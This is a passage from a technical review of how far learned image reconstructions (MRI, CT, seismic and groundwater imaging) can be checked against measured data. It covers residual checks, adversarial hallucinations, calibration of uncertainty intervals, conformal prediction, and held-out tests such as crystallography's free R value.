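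The two groups overlapped almost completely, except for a cluster of very low similarities among the U-Net's brain images that appeared in no other group. Buğday and colleagues conclude that standard image metrics cannot reliably detect these hallucinations.

The metrics may fail partly because a neural network and total variation produce rather different images even from a clean scan. Each metric also averages over the whole image, so a short line adds little to the existing difference. But none of these metrics compares an output with k-space, so their failure is not evidence about the residual. The residual might separate the groups better than these metrics for the U-Net, but no better for a network that fits its data closely.

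Buğday and colleagues also infer that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. The attack does not show this, because it took up to 150 calculated steps to find each perturbation. To test this, they would have to add random noise of the same size and count the failures.

### Are traditional methods more robust?

Antun and colleagues found that perturbations which ruined a network's output had no effect on a traditional sparse method. However, the comparison was uneven because they had designed those perturbations against the network. A fair comparison would also test perturbations designed against the sparse method.

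Buğday and colleagues report that in 2021 Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel attacked a U-Net, E2E-VarNet and traditional methods, with perturbations made for each one, and found that all were vulnerable. The failures of CG-SENSE, GRAPPA and multi-coil compressed sensing in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggest that traditional methods are vulnerable.

Genzel, Macdonald and März studied this question in *Solving inverse problems with deep neural networks – robustness included?* Two other groups describe the results in ways that differ less than they seem to. According to Buğday and colleagues, the paper found neural networks resilient to adversarial perturbations and treated total variation as provably robust. Gottschling and colleagues say that the same paper, together with work by Darestani and colleagues, shows that both sparse methods and networks are susceptible to worst-case noise.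 Every method's error grows as the perturbation grows, and whether someone calls a method resilient or susceptible depends on how much growth they expected.

The theory supports traditional methods only under certain conditions. Gottschling and colleagues show that their two-image argument generally does not apply to a sparse method if the instrument has the robust null space property, because two nearly sparse images with nearly the same data must then be nearly identical. Multi-coil MRI at high acceleration may not satisfy such a condition well, which Gottschling and colleagues suggest contributed to the instability that Darestani and colleagues saw.

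The instability can come from the problem or from the method. If two realistic objects produce nearly the same data, any method that is accurate on both must be unstable, whether or not it uses learning. If the data do determine the object well and a network is still unstable, the instability comes from the network, and a better one may exist. Buğday and colleagues mention FIRENETs, a family of networks with provable stability. Neither Heckel and colleagues, in their 2024 review, nor Buğday and colleagues, in 2026, regard the comparison between learned and traditional methods as settled.

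The residual is a poor referee in this dispute. CG-SENSE does nothing except minimise it, and its images failed under the attack.

### Using consistency as a defence

The check still limits an adversary. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a false detail that passes the check changes the data by at most 2ε, twice the noise limit. The proof does not depend on where the noise comes from, so it also holds for adversarial noise. An attacker who can shift the toy reading by at most 0.5 can therefore get (0.1, 5) past the check, but not (8, 2).

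This protection holds only if the measurements are genuine to within the noise. Someone who can rewrite the stored data may replace the reading of 10 with 12, and an accurate, untampered method may then return (8, 2) with a residual of zero. The equivalent in a hospital would be putting another patient's scan in the file. The check compares an output with the recorded data, so the record must be protected separately.

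Correcting the output to fit the data is a more active defence. Suppose an attack makes a network return (9, 4) for a reading of 10.1. An exact correction moves this to about (7.6, 1.2), which reduces the error from 3.6 to 1.8 but also removes the residual of 6.9 that would have warned the user. If the instrument measures some directions weakly, Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that the correction itself can damage the output. Repeating the correction until the residual disappears does not solve this, because a ruined image may fit the data perfectly.

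One could instead calculate the measurements that the system's output implies, possibly for a different sampling pattern, and reconstruct the image again from them. If the second image differs from the first, something is unstable. This can expose an output that depended on a delicate perturbation, particularly if the output did not fit the original data, because the simulated data then lack the perturbation.

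But the cycle adds no information about the object, because the simulated measurements come from the network's output. If a network returns (0.1, 5) for a reading of 10.1, the simulated reading is again 10.1, so the network returns (0.1, 5) again. In Iagaru and colleagues' digit experiment, the false 9 remained after such a cycle every time.

An attacker who knows about a defence can plan for it. Buğday and colleagues note that their attack did not try to evade the image metrics, but could have done so by including them in its objective. They expect trained detectors to fail for the same reason, and call for methods that come with a proof. An attack's objective could also include the residual, or the difference between two passes through a cycle. A proof exists for the residual, but it covers only false details that change the data by more than 2ε.

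## Does a system's stated uncertainty show where the data are silent?

A residual cannot reveal an error in the null space, but a system could still warn users by stating how uncertain each part of its output is. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that traditional methods tend to leave recognisable artefacts when the data determine little, so a viewer can judge fairly easily how far to trust the image. A neural network's image, however, may look equally convincing everywhere, so viewers need a calculated estimate of its uncertainty.

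### Reading doubt from many samples

One way to estimate uncertainty is to generate many images that fit the same data and see how much they differ, as Edupuganti and colleagues did with 1,000 images of each knee. Software can then map the standard deviation of each pixel across the images. According to Iagaru and colleagues, researchers take larger variation in these maps to mean that a hallucination is more likely.

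The two-pixel instrument measures a + 2b and gives an exact reading of 10. The learned prior is centred on (6, 2), and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The system returns images such as (6, 2), (7, 1.5) and (5, 2.5), all with a residual of zero. Over many samples, the first pixel averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the system can state a 95% interval of 4.2 to 7.8.

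The reading has hardly narrowed this interval, because the standard deviation was already 1 before the measurement and the data don't change the prior's spread along the null space. If the reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it reduces the spread along the measured direction, (1, 2), from 1 to 0.22. An instrument ten times as precise would reduce it to 0.02. The spread along (2, −1) stays at 1 with either instrument.

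If the training images had varied half as much, the stated interval would be 5.1 to 6.9. The system would seem more certain with no more information about the object, and every sample would still fit the data perfectly. If the true image is (2, 4), neither interval contains the true value.

*Position-Blind Ptychography* (2025) covers reconstructing images from scattered light or X-rays. When the real objects differed from the training images, a generative network added features like those it was trained on. The paper notes that simple priors also cause errors, but that people can usually spot and explain these more easily. Iagaru and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates from such models may show high confidence in a hallucinated feature.

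*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) uses the likelihood to build a set of images that are statistically compatible with a CT scan, and flags any generated image outside the set as a hallucination. Images inside the set were significantly more accurate. But like the residual, this test cannot distinguish between images that differ only in the null space.

### Checking stated probabilities against the truth

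The usual test of an uncertainty estimate is its coverage, meaning how often the stated interval contains the true value. If a system gives 95% intervals for 1,000 comparable objects, about 950 of those intervals should contain the true value.

Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, explain why this test needs outside information. Every probability that a Bayesian method reports would be correct if real objects followed its prior exactly and its forward model and computation were exact. The method assumes these conditions, so only a comparison with real objects can show whether its probabilities are correct in practice.

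Researchers tested five imaging methods, ranging from a traditional smoothness prior to a diffusion model. They simulated measurements of images from a test set, used each method to compute a region that should contain the true image with a given probability, and counted how often it did. In a few cases, the reported probabilities broadly matched the observed frequencies, but in general they were unreliable. Some methods produced accurate images but poor uncertainty estimates, so an accurate image doesn't show that its uncertainty estimate is reliable.

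### Priors trained on older reconstructions

Hospitals and geophysical companies seldom have ground-truth images, so engineers often train a prior on archived images that an older method reconstructed. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) works out what such a prior contains.

Suppose first that the older method was Bayesian and that, for each measurement, the archive stores one random sample from its posterior. Let p_old(x) be the older method's prior, and p_old(y) the probability it gave to measurements y. In the limit of a very large archive, the probability of an image x in the archive is

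p_new(x) = p_old(x) × average of p(y | x) / p_old(y)

where the average runs over the real measurements. Statisticians will recognise this as one step of expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for adjusting a distribution until it accounts better for the observed data.

The averaged factor depends on x only through its predicted measurements, Ax. The images (6, 2) and (2, 4) have the same predicted measurements, so they get the same factor. If the older method assigned (2, 4) three times the probability of (6, 2), then (2, 4) is also three times as common in the archive, whatever the real objects were like. The archive can correct the older method's assumptions about how common a reading of 10 is, but not its assumptions about which image produced that reading. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that repeating the process with new measurements from the same instrument never removes this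 limitation.

The problem is worse when an archive stores only the single best reconstruction for each measurement, as most do. If the older method returned the image with the least energy, readings of 5, 10 and 15 gave (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). In every archived image, the second pixel is exactly twice the first. A network that learns this rule perfectly will return (2, 4) for every reading of 10, with zero uncertainty. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that the same collapse happens with any method that minimises a misfit plus a penalty. In practice, a network smooths its training data slightly, so it gives a very narrow interval instead of a single point. The width of that interval depends on the smoothing, not on how much real objects vary.

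These results concern an archive made with the same instrument as the new measurements. An archive of complete MRI scans, by contrast, contains information about the k-space points that a faster scan skips. The problem is most serious where nobody ever takes complete measurements, as with rock several kilometres underground.

### How much coverage a narrow prior loses

For Gaussian distributions, one can calculate the loss exactly. Let s be the prior's standard deviation along a direction in the null space and s* the standard deviation of the real objects there. If the prior is centred correctly, a nominal 95% interval reaches 1.96s to either side of the centre. Measured in units of the real variation, that is 1.96 × s/s*, so the coverage is

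C = 2Φ(1.96 × s/s*) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. If the prior's spread is half the true spread, then C = 2Φ(0.98) − 1 ≈ 0.67. In the toy example, this happens if the real objects vary along (2, −1) with a standard deviation of 2 and the prior assumes 1. The system then states the interval 4.2 to 7.8 for the first pixel and is wrong for one object in three.

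The centre of the prior may be wrong too, which lowers the coverage further. The table applies the more general formula in the paper.

| Prior's spread relative to the true spread | Coverage if the centre is right | Coverage if the centre is off by one true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 83% |
| Half | 67% | 47% |
| A quarter | 38% | 24% |

The measurements cannot determine which row applies. Two populations of objects that differ only along the null space produce the same distribution of measurements, so no statistic calculated from the data can distinguish them.

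Simulation-based calibration, a common self-test, can't detect a wrong prior. It draws an object from the system's own prior, simulates a measurement, and checks where the object ranks among the system's samples. Because the object came from that same prior, it looks like any other sample whenever the computation is correct, so the system passes. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad also reject two ways of correcting the spread in the null space: pooling the archives of several methods, and checking one computation against another that uses the same prior.

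They also prove that no rule for calculating a finite interval from the measurements and the archive can guarantee any coverage in the null space. If a rule returns an interval of width 4, and the real objects have a standard deviation of 100 along a direction in the null space, the interval contains the truth less than 2% of the time. The data would look the same if the standard deviation were 1, so nothing in them could make the rule return a wider interval. For any finite width, a large enough standard deviation brings the coverage arbitrarily close to zero.

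The proof allows the real variation to be arbitrarily large, but a physical limit can rule this out. If neither toy pixel can be negative, a reading of 10 guarantees that the first pixel is between 0 and 10, though this interval is more than twice as wide as the one the system stated.

### Seismic images and groundwater

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tested the theory in two simulated problems where they knew the true objects. In each, they trained two priors of the same design, one on the true objects and the other on an archive of single best reconstructions.

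The seismic problem was to image rock layers from the echoes of 12 sound sources, recorded at 24 receivers. The priors were diffusion models. This instrument measures some directions extremely weakly. The researchers counted a direction as unmeasured if the squared size of its effect on the data was below 1% of the median for well-measured directions. The groundwater problem was to estimate how easily water flows through the ground from pressure readings at 33 sensors. The priors were normalising flows, another kind of generative network. With 100 unknown numbers and 33 readings, to a first approximation, at least 67 directions have no effect on the data.

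The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the truth.

| Problem | Prior trained on | Measured directions | Unmeasured directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | True objects | 95% | 96% |
| Seismic | Older reconstructions | 96% | 84% |
| Groundwater | True objects | 93% | 94% |
| Groundwater | Older reconstructions | 85% | 22% |

In the groundwater problem, the older method used the correct prior for the ground, so its 22% coverage came from keeping only the best reconstruction of each object. Coverage was 85% in the measured directions, and a user who saw only those would have had little reason to expect this failure.

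The coverage shortfall was smaller and less uniform in the seismic experiment. In the weakly measured directions, nominal 50% intervals were too wide, containing the truth 69% of the time, and intervals became too narrow only at higher nominal levels. When the researchers compared the two priors along randomly chosen directions instead of weakly measured ones, the difference disappeared, which suggests that the missing measurements caused it. Both experiments used synthetic truths, and the groundwater coverage was measured on only 24 test objects for each trained network.

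The forward model shows which quantities the data leave undetermined, though the samples do not reliably do so. Before training any network, one can calculate what fraction of each reported quantity lies in the null space. In the toy example, the first pixel lies 80% in the null space and the second 20%, while the sum a + 2b lies entirely outside it. Even a narrow interval for the first pixel therefore comes mostly from the prior. For large instruments, Siahkoohi and Alemohammad test one direction at a time, which finds some of the unmeasured directions but not necessarily all. The calculation identifies which intervals depend on the prior but cannot show whether the prior is right.

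### Silent failures

A wrong interval does less harm if a diagnostic raises an alarm. Gianni (2026), in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, counts silent failures, defined as cases where the true value lies outside the stated interval and no diagnostic raises an alarm.

In an idealised case, where everything is Gaussian and the prior is correct, one can calculate the risk. Someone adds a defect in the null space that changes the quantity of interest by e, and the system states a standard deviation of s. Averaged over ordinary objects, the probability of a silent failure is

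P(no alarm) × [Φ(−1.96 − e/s) + Φ(−1.96 + e/s)]

The defect doesn't affect the data, so the diagnostics can only raise an alarm by chance. If they do so 5% of the time, the risk of a silent failure is about 16% when e = s and 81% when e = 3s. The risk therefore grows with the size of the hidden defect, even though a larger defect would be easier to detect in a measured region.

For the main experiment, Gianni simulated new scans of real 64-by-64-pixel CT images and deleted every ray that passed through a disc with a radius of 7 pixels, which put the disc entirely in the null space. Two learned systems, both using the same generative network as a prior, estimated the average X-ray attenuation inside the disc and gave a 95% interval. VAE-Laplace found the best-fitting image and estimated the uncertainty around it. VAE-EKI adjusted 200 candidate images together until they fitted the data.

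On ordinary images, the systems' original 95% intervals for the disc contained the truth only about 70% of the time. Gianni used 200 calibration images to more than double the intervals' width, which raised coverage on new ordinary images to 93% and 94.5%. The systems also had nine diagnostics, most based on the residual, with a combined threshold set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

Gianni then added 240 different errors to the images, a quarter of them in the hidden disc. Some were small bright spots or voids, and others were pieces transplanted from unfamiliar objects such as nuts and titanium screws. Neither learned system raised an alarm for any of the spots or voids in the disc. VAE-Laplace failed silently in 53% of the trials with these spots and voids and in 55% of the trials with transplanted pieces. For bright spots, its silent failure rate rose with the spot's strength from 35%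 to 71% and then 87%, consistent with the idealised calculation.

These rates include some failures that the added errors did not cause. The main experiment used only five images, and about 20% of the trials on those images were silent failures even without an added error. In a follow-up with 20 images, spots and voids in the disc raised the silent-failure rate by 40 percentage points, while those just outside it made almost no difference.

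To predict which errors would fail silently, Gianni also ranked all 240 by risk before any trial, using a score based on the learned prior, the forward model, the noise and the diagnostics. The rank correlation between this score and the observed failure rates was 0.79 for VAE-Laplace and 0.84 for VAE-EKI, where 1 would mean an identical order.

A simpler score did as well, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.87. It used the forward model, the noise and the size of each error's effect on the disc, but not the detailed structure of the learned prior. It also used the learned system's typical modelling error and average uncertainty. Without these, the correlations were only 0.66 and 0.69, although the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Even a score that recorded only whether an error was in the hidden region had correlations of 0.63 and 0.66. Gianni concludes that silent failures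 depend mainly on what the instrument can reach and which quantity the user wants.

Noisy measurements had a different effect from missing ones. When Gianni kept the rays through the centre but made them very noisy, the original intervals contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time on ordinary images.

The study is a single-author preprint that used simulated measurements and one generative network. Slices of the same physical samples appeared in both training and testing. Gianni chose the errors, so the failure rates are not estimates of what a hospital or factory would see. The comparisons with simpler scores came after the main results were known. An AI assistant wrote the code and drafted the text under Gianni's direction, and Gianni has published the code and records.

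### What a few references buy

A small number of objects with known ground truth can correct uncertainty intervals that no amount of ordinary data could correct. The standard technique is split-conformal prediction, which Siahkoohi and Alemohammad apply to the null space. These reference objects must be comparable to the new object, and the system must not have trained on them.

Suppose someone has established the true first pixel of nine earlier objects. For each, divide the system's error by the standard deviation it stated. The nine scores, in order, are

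0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 2.9, 3.6

With correct Gaussian uncertainties, only about one score in 20 would exceed 2, so these scores suggest overconfidence. For a new object, the system gives a value of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.89. If the new object is comparable to the other nine, its unknown score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so with 90% probability it is at most 3.6, the largest of the nine known scores. The conformal interval is therefore 6 ± 3.6 × 0.89, or 2.8 to 9.2, while the system's own 90% interval is 4.5 to 7.5.

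This argument doesn't assume that the prior is correct. A bad prior makes the interval wide but doesn't reduce its coverage. With k references and a permitted error rate of α, the rule uses the score in position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 95% interval needs at least 19 references, because 20 × 0.95 = 19. With fewer, the rule returns an infinite interval.

Detecting that a prior is too narrow can take fewer references. According to Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, if the distributions are Gaussian, seven references give an 80% chance of noticing that the real spread along one direction is twice the stated one. If the real spread is only 1.2 times the stated one, it takes 91 references. These numbers do not depend on how weakly the instrument measures the direction. In the groundwater problem, conformal intervals came close to their nominal coverage with both priors, but those from the archive-trained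 prior had to become much wider.

Other work tries to make such intervals more useful. *QUTCC* (2025) produces conformal intervals for images that are narrower than those of earlier methods. If a doctor relies on five separate 95% intervals, at least one could be wrong for as many as 25% of patients. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction* addresses this by guaranteeing coverage for all the quantities together.

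All of these guarantees are averages. Among 100 patients, 90% intervals could contain the truth for all 90 with ordinary anatomy, miss it for all 10 with a rare injury, and still have exactly 90% coverage. The guarantees also average over possible sets of references. With nine references, about one set in 20 gives nominal 90% intervals that contain the truth less than 72% of the time. With 99 references, that threshold rises to about 85%.

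A doctor would like 90% coverage for patients with this particular scan. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, explain that nobody can check this directly, because a dataset typically contains only one true object for each measurement. No method can guarantee this coverage without assumptions about the distribution of objects. Average coverage is a weak requirement, because a system could meet it by ignoring the scan and always stating the range that contains 90% of all patients.

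Remy and colleagues propose a stricter training objective. It compares the stated probabilities with the truth in many regions at different positions, which vary with the measurement. In theory, it reaches its minimum only when the system's distribution is the true posterior. Of the training objectives they tested, only this one produced well-calibrated samples in all three imaging problems. But training requires pairs of objects and measurements. If the "true" objects in those pairs are older reconstructions, the system will be calibrated to the older method.

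Comparable references are hardest to find for the cases that matter most. Widening the intervals restored coverage on ordinary images but did not prevent the silent failures on images with added spots and screws, because Gianni's calibration images contained nothing like them.

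## Can held-out or additional measurements verify more?

Suppose the true toy image (a, b) is (8, 1). An instrument that measures a + 2b reads 10, and three methods return (2, 4), (0, 5) and (6, 2), all with a residual of zero. A held-out measurement of a − b, which none of the methods used, reads 7. The three outputs predict −2, −5 and 4, so with noise of at most 0.5, all three fail. A second reading of a + 2b would not have exposed any of them, because all three predict 10 again.

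An output that passes both checks must be within a distance of 1 of the true image. For each reading, the values predicted from the output and from the true image both lie within 0.5 of the measured value, so they differ by at most 1. Any change to the image that alters both a + 2b and a − b by at most 1 has a length of at most 1. With the first reading alone, (0, 5) passed with an error of 8.9.

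### What a held-out measurement can test

Let B be the forward model of the held-out measurement. If an output fits the original, noiseless data exactly, its error n lies in the null space of A. Its prediction of the held-out measurement is off by Bn, so the check detects the error only if Bn is larger than the noise could produce. The output (6, 2) has error (−2, 1), so its prediction of a − b is off by −3.

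An error that lies in the null space of both A and B passes both checks. If the image had a third pixel that affected neither reading, a system could give that pixel any wrong value and neither check would detect the error. A held-out measurement that only combines the original ones, such as 2a + 4b, tests nothing new, because every error that passed the first check also passes the second.

A held-out reading can test a system even when the system forces its outputs to fit the first reading. If each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 9, five images fit the first reading of 10, and a system that picks one of them at random always passes the first check. The values of a − b for these images are −5, −2, 1, 4 and 7, so only (8, 1) matches the held-out reading of 7. Because the system didn't use that reading to choose its image, passing the second check raises the chance that the output is correct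 from 1 in 5 to certainty.

If the system had also used the reading of 7, it would have found (8, 1) directly, but no measurement would have been left to test that answer. A measurement can first test one output and then help produce a better one, but the better output then needs a new test.

### The free R value

Crystallographers have withheld data in this way since the 1990s. They send X-rays through a crystal and record the strengths of thousands of diffracted beams, called reflections. They then build a model of the molecule, atom by atom, and refine it, which means adjusting it until it predicts the recorded strengths. The usual measure of the misfit is the R value:

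R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

where F_obs is the observed amplitude of a reflection and F_calc the one calculated from the model. If three reflections have observed amplitudes of 10, 20 and 30, and the model gives 12, 19 and 27, then R = (2 + 1 + 3)/60 = 0.10.

*Model versus experimental data* (Kleywegt, 2006) recalls that crystallographers used to take an R value below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct. But they can lower R almost at will by giving the model more adjustable numbers or by discarding data. *On vital aid* (2009), a guide to checking crystal structures, mentions an experiment in which researchers deliberately traced a protein chain backwards and still refined the model to a good R value.

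Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). Before refinement begins, crystallographers set aside a random test set, usually 5–10% of the reflections. They refine the model on the rest, the working set, and then apply the same formula to the test set. Training slides from Berkeley Lab state that nobody may use the test reflections to improve the model in any way.

If extra adjustable numbers only fit noise, R falls but the free R value does not, so the gap between the two indicates how far the model has overfitted the data. Among the published values listed in *Bias in cross-validated free R factors* (Fabiola, Korostelev and Chapman, 2006), R was 10.8% and the free R value 12.3% for the enzyme arginine kinase. For another enzyme, measured in less detail, they were 22.5% and 29.4%. A model with a small gap can still fit both sets badly. Kleywegt cites Brünger's advice to treat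 any model with a free R value above 40% with caution.

Each reflection is a Fourier value, like a point in k-space. An atomic model links these values, because moving one atom changes nearly all of them. A model with the wrong atoms may be adjusted to match the working reflections, but it is unlikely to match the held-out ones. In Brünger's examples, the free R value correlated strongly with the accuracy of the model's phases, which is useful because direct measurements of the phases are often inaccurate or missing. However, the test set does not check details finer than those captured in the crystal's reflections.

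### When the test data are not independent

Crystallographers can withhold a small portion of the reflections without seriously affecting the result, according to a software manual from NIDDK, a US health research institute. They can do this because the reflections are partly redundant, but that redundancy can also weaken the test. The molecules in a crystal sit in disordered liquid, which contributes less to the diffraction pattern, so there are more reflections than are needed to describe the molecules. Neighbouring reflections are therefore related, and a model fitted to one will tend to match the other even if it was fitted to noise.

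Fabiola and colleagues measured the effect by refining models with two matched test sets. For one set, they also removed the most closely related reflections from the working data. This raised the free R value by about half a percentage point for two ordinary proteins. The effect was larger for a virus whose crystal contained 180 symmetry-related copies of the same protein. Its R was 33.6% and its usual free R was 33.9%, which suggests almost no overfitting, but free R rose to 37.0% when the related reflections were removed.

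The two figures, 33.6% and 33.9%, thus agreed almost perfectly partly because of the symmetry. A held-out value that follows from the values already used is like a second reading of a + 2b. Fabiola and colleagues reduced this bias but could not remove it when there were many copies, because excluding every related reflection would have left too few to refine the model.

### Splitting the data of an MRI scan

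Some MRI networks learn from a similar split, which avoids the need for fully sampled training scans. Yaman and colleagues called their version self-supervised learning via data undersampling, or SSDU. As *Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Learning for MRI Reconstruction* (2021) explains, SSDU divides the k-space points measured in each scan into two sets, Θ and Λ, with no points in common. The network and its data-consistency steps receive only the values in Θ. Training then minimises the average of

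L( y_Λ , E_Λ f(y_Θ) )

where f is the network, E_Λ calculates the values its image implies at the points in Λ, and L measures how far they are from the measured values, y_Λ. A later version divides each scan in several different ways and reportedly produces better images than a single split.

*Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) concludes that SSDU handles noise well, even though it learns only from noisy, incomplete scans. A network cannot copy the noise at points it never receives, so it does best by predicting the underlying signal.

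However, the split exists only during training, and the finished network receives all the measured points. In *Optimized Multi-Contrast Self-Supervised MRI Reconstruction using Learned k-space Partitioning* (2026), which extends SSDU to several types of MRI image at once, the last step also replaces the estimated k-space lines with the measured ones. No measurement is then left to test the patient's image. Crystallographers also commonly return the test reflections for the final rounds of refinement, once both R values have settled, according to *Free R factor*, an entry in the International Union of Crystallography's dictionary.

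The split also doesn't test the points that the scanner skipped. *Rethinking the optimization process for self-supervised model-driven MRI reconstruction* (2022) notes that SSDU can't precisely constrain these points, and that errors there build up over the rounds of an unrolled network. If the sampling pattern changes from scan to scan, a point missing from one patient's data will be present in another's, and training can use it. But points that every scan skips never affect the training.

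Testing one patient's image would also require withholding measurements during reconstruction. For a scan with an acceleration factor of 4, withholding 10% of the measurements raises the effective factor to 4.4, and withholding 40% raises it to 6.7. The tested image is therefore made from less data than the scanner collected, and is not the best one available. Splitting is even more demanding when a network trains on the patient's own scan. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Framework for Splitting-based Self-Supervised MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes methods that divide a single scan into three parts, for input, training and validation.

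A few test points chosen at random can be used to estimate the error at all the rest. In single-coil MRI, Parseval's theorem implies that the total squared error of an image equals the total squared error at its k-space points, up to a fixed factor. Suppose the scanner measures a random sample of the points that the fast scan skipped, and the network does not receive these values. The average squared mismatch at these points, minus the part due to noise, is then an unbiased estimate of the average squared error at all the skipped points.

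Such a test could show that a network fills in the null space accurately overall, but it could not confirm any particular detail. A small false lesion adds very little to the average error over the 49,000 points that a 256-by-256 scan skips at an acceleration factor of 4. Points withheld from the fast scan would be a poor substitute, because they lie mostly near the centre of k-space.

### Repeat scans and other instruments

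New measurements can test an image without withholding any of the original data from its reconstruction. Repeating a fast scan with the same sampling pattern reduces the effect of noise but leaves the same gaps. If the second scan covers a different quarter of k-space, it tests the first image at those points but leaves half of k-space unmeasured. A fully sampled scan tests the whole image down to the scanner's resolution, but taking one for every patient would defeat the purpose of the fast scan. Patients can also move between scans, so a mismatch does not prove that the first image was wrong.

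A few readings from a different kind of instrument may be enough if they cover what the first instrument misses. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad suggest supplementing seismic surveys with well logs, which record rock properties directly along a borehole. Their theorem on archives shows that when engineers reconstruct each object from the combined data of several instruments and train a prior on the results, the older method's assumptions remain in the prior only in the null space that all the instruments share.

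Measurements have to be combined before reconstruction. In the toy example, a least-energy method returns (2, 4) for a + 2b = 10 and (3.5, −3.5) for a − b = 7. An archive that pools these outputs contains two wrong images, and their average, (2.75, 0.25), is also wrong. If the method receives both readings together, it returns the correct image, (8, 1).

A new measurement may also fail to correct an assumption that was built into the older method as a certainty. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad show that if the older method's prior has no variation in some direction, the archive never acquires any there, however many times engineers rebuild it with new data. Their proof of full recovery therefore requires a prior that rules out no value.

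### Six boreholes

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tried adding measurements to their simulated groundwater problem, in which 33 pressure sensors had left the learned prior badly overconfident. The ground could vary in 100 independent directions, and small changes around a typical state had no effect on the sensors in 69 of them. The researchers added six simulated boreholes, each directly measuring how easily water flows at one location. They chose the locations one at a time, each time picking the one that would reveal the most about the 69 directions.

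The boreholes measured six of these directions, and the 63 they left unmeasured served as a control. The researchers then rebuilt the archive from the original sensor readings plus the borehole readings, so that only the boreholes could add information. They trained three versions of the generative network on each of three sets, which were the original archive, the new archive and the true objects.

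With the original archive, the network reported almost no variation in any of the 69 directions. With the new archive, the reported variation in the six measured directions rose towards the true variation but fell short of it, because the archive still stored only single best reconstructions. In the other 63 directions, the network remained almost as overconfident as before.

Its reported variation there did rise slightly, which might have meant that information was leaking into directions the boreholes didn't measure. Two further tests point to the network's own smoothing instead:

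- A placebo measurement, altered so that it contained nothing about the 69 directions, raised the variation in the 63 directions by more than the real boreholes did.
- Adding noise to the borehole readings gradually undid the improvement in the six directions but hardly affected the other 63. Leaking information would have weakened along with the readings.

This is good evidence that each well-chosen measurement repairs about one direction. Repairing all 69 would therefore take about 69 such measurements, unless outside knowledge links the directions. The objects and readings were synthetic, and Siahkoohi and Alemohammad do not claim that a prior trained with a few real wells would give reliable intervals.

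### Choosing the measurement that separates the candidates

When only a few more measurements can be taken, the most useful are those whose predicted results differ among the remaining candidates. The table compares four possible second measurements for the toy image.

| Second measurement | Prediction from (2, 4) | From (0, 5) | From (6, 2) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
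| a + b | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| a − b | −2 | −5 | 4 | 9 |

If the noise is the same for all four, a − b is the best choice, and working this out doesn't require knowing the true image.

Jin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for generative networks. The instrument first takes part of its measurements, and the network produces several images that could explain them. Software finds the main directions in which these images differ, collected in a matrix U. It then adds measurements one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

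log det(UᵀAᵀAU + τI)

where A contains all the measurements chosen so far and τ is a small constant. The determinant reflects the volume that the candidates' differences fill once the instrument has measured them. It is small if any of the main differences hardly affects the data. After the last measurement, the network reconstructs the image from all the data.

They tested this on three simulated tasks with 100 images each. For handwritten digits, the instrument measured seven rows of pixels and then four more. For CT scans of digits, it used seven angles and then seven more. For MRI, it measured 37 lines of k-space and then 16 more, for an acceleration factor of 6. The table shows the average relative errors.

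| Task | Later measurements chosen for each image | All measurements fixed in advance with the same score | Best conventional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 11 rows | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.203 |
| CT, 14 angles | 0.315 | 0.321 | 0.323 |
| MRI, 53 lines | 0.062 | not tested | 0.066 |

The gain was substantial for the rows but small for CT, where the individual choice beat the fixed one on only 54 of the 100 images. For MRI, the starting pattern mattered more than the later choices. When the first lines were evenly spaced, choosing the rest for each image reduced the error from 0.119 to 0.095. A conventional pattern that sampled the centre more densely reached 0.078 without any individual choices.

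Another weakness of the MRI result is that the test images came from a generative model trained on MRI scans, not from patients, so they were the kind of image such a model is likely to generate. The procedure relies on what the network is likely to generate, because it chooses measurements that distinguish between the network's candidate images. If none of these candidates contains a patient's unusual injury, the procedure has no basis for favoring a measurement that would reveal it.

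Jin and colleagues used the added measurements to improve the image, but someone could first use them to test it. Before the second stage, the network would predict the chosen readings from its first image. These are the readings on which the candidates disagree most, so a wrong candidate is unlikely to get them all right. A mismatch would show that the first image was wrong, while a match would support it over the alternatives the network had considered.

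### Errors that all the data share

Random errors differ from one reading to the next, so taking more readings reduces their effect. *On vital aid* explains that systematic errors are reproducible and that repetition doesn't reduce them. Held-out readings from the same instrument may contain the same systematic errors.

Suppose a faulty detector makes every reading 10% too high. For the true image (8, 1), the readings of a + 2b and a − b are 11 and 7.7. The image (8.8, 1.1) fits both exactly, so a system that returns it passes both the original check and the held-out one. It would also pass any number of further checks against readings from the same detector. A second, separately calibrated detector would probably expose the fault, and so would a scan of an object of known brightness.

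*On vital aid* describes a real error of this kind. Two structures published in 2004 had seriously wrong dimensions for the crystal's repeating unit because of a mistake in the X-ray wavelength. The mistake affected working and test reflections alike, but one of the models still had an R value above 0.3, which is suspiciously high for such detailed data. Correcting the dimensions lowered R values by about 0.1. The original fit was probably poor because refinement keeps the distances between atoms close to known values, which did not suit a crystal of the wrong size. Without those known distances, a rescaled molecule might have fitted the data just as well.

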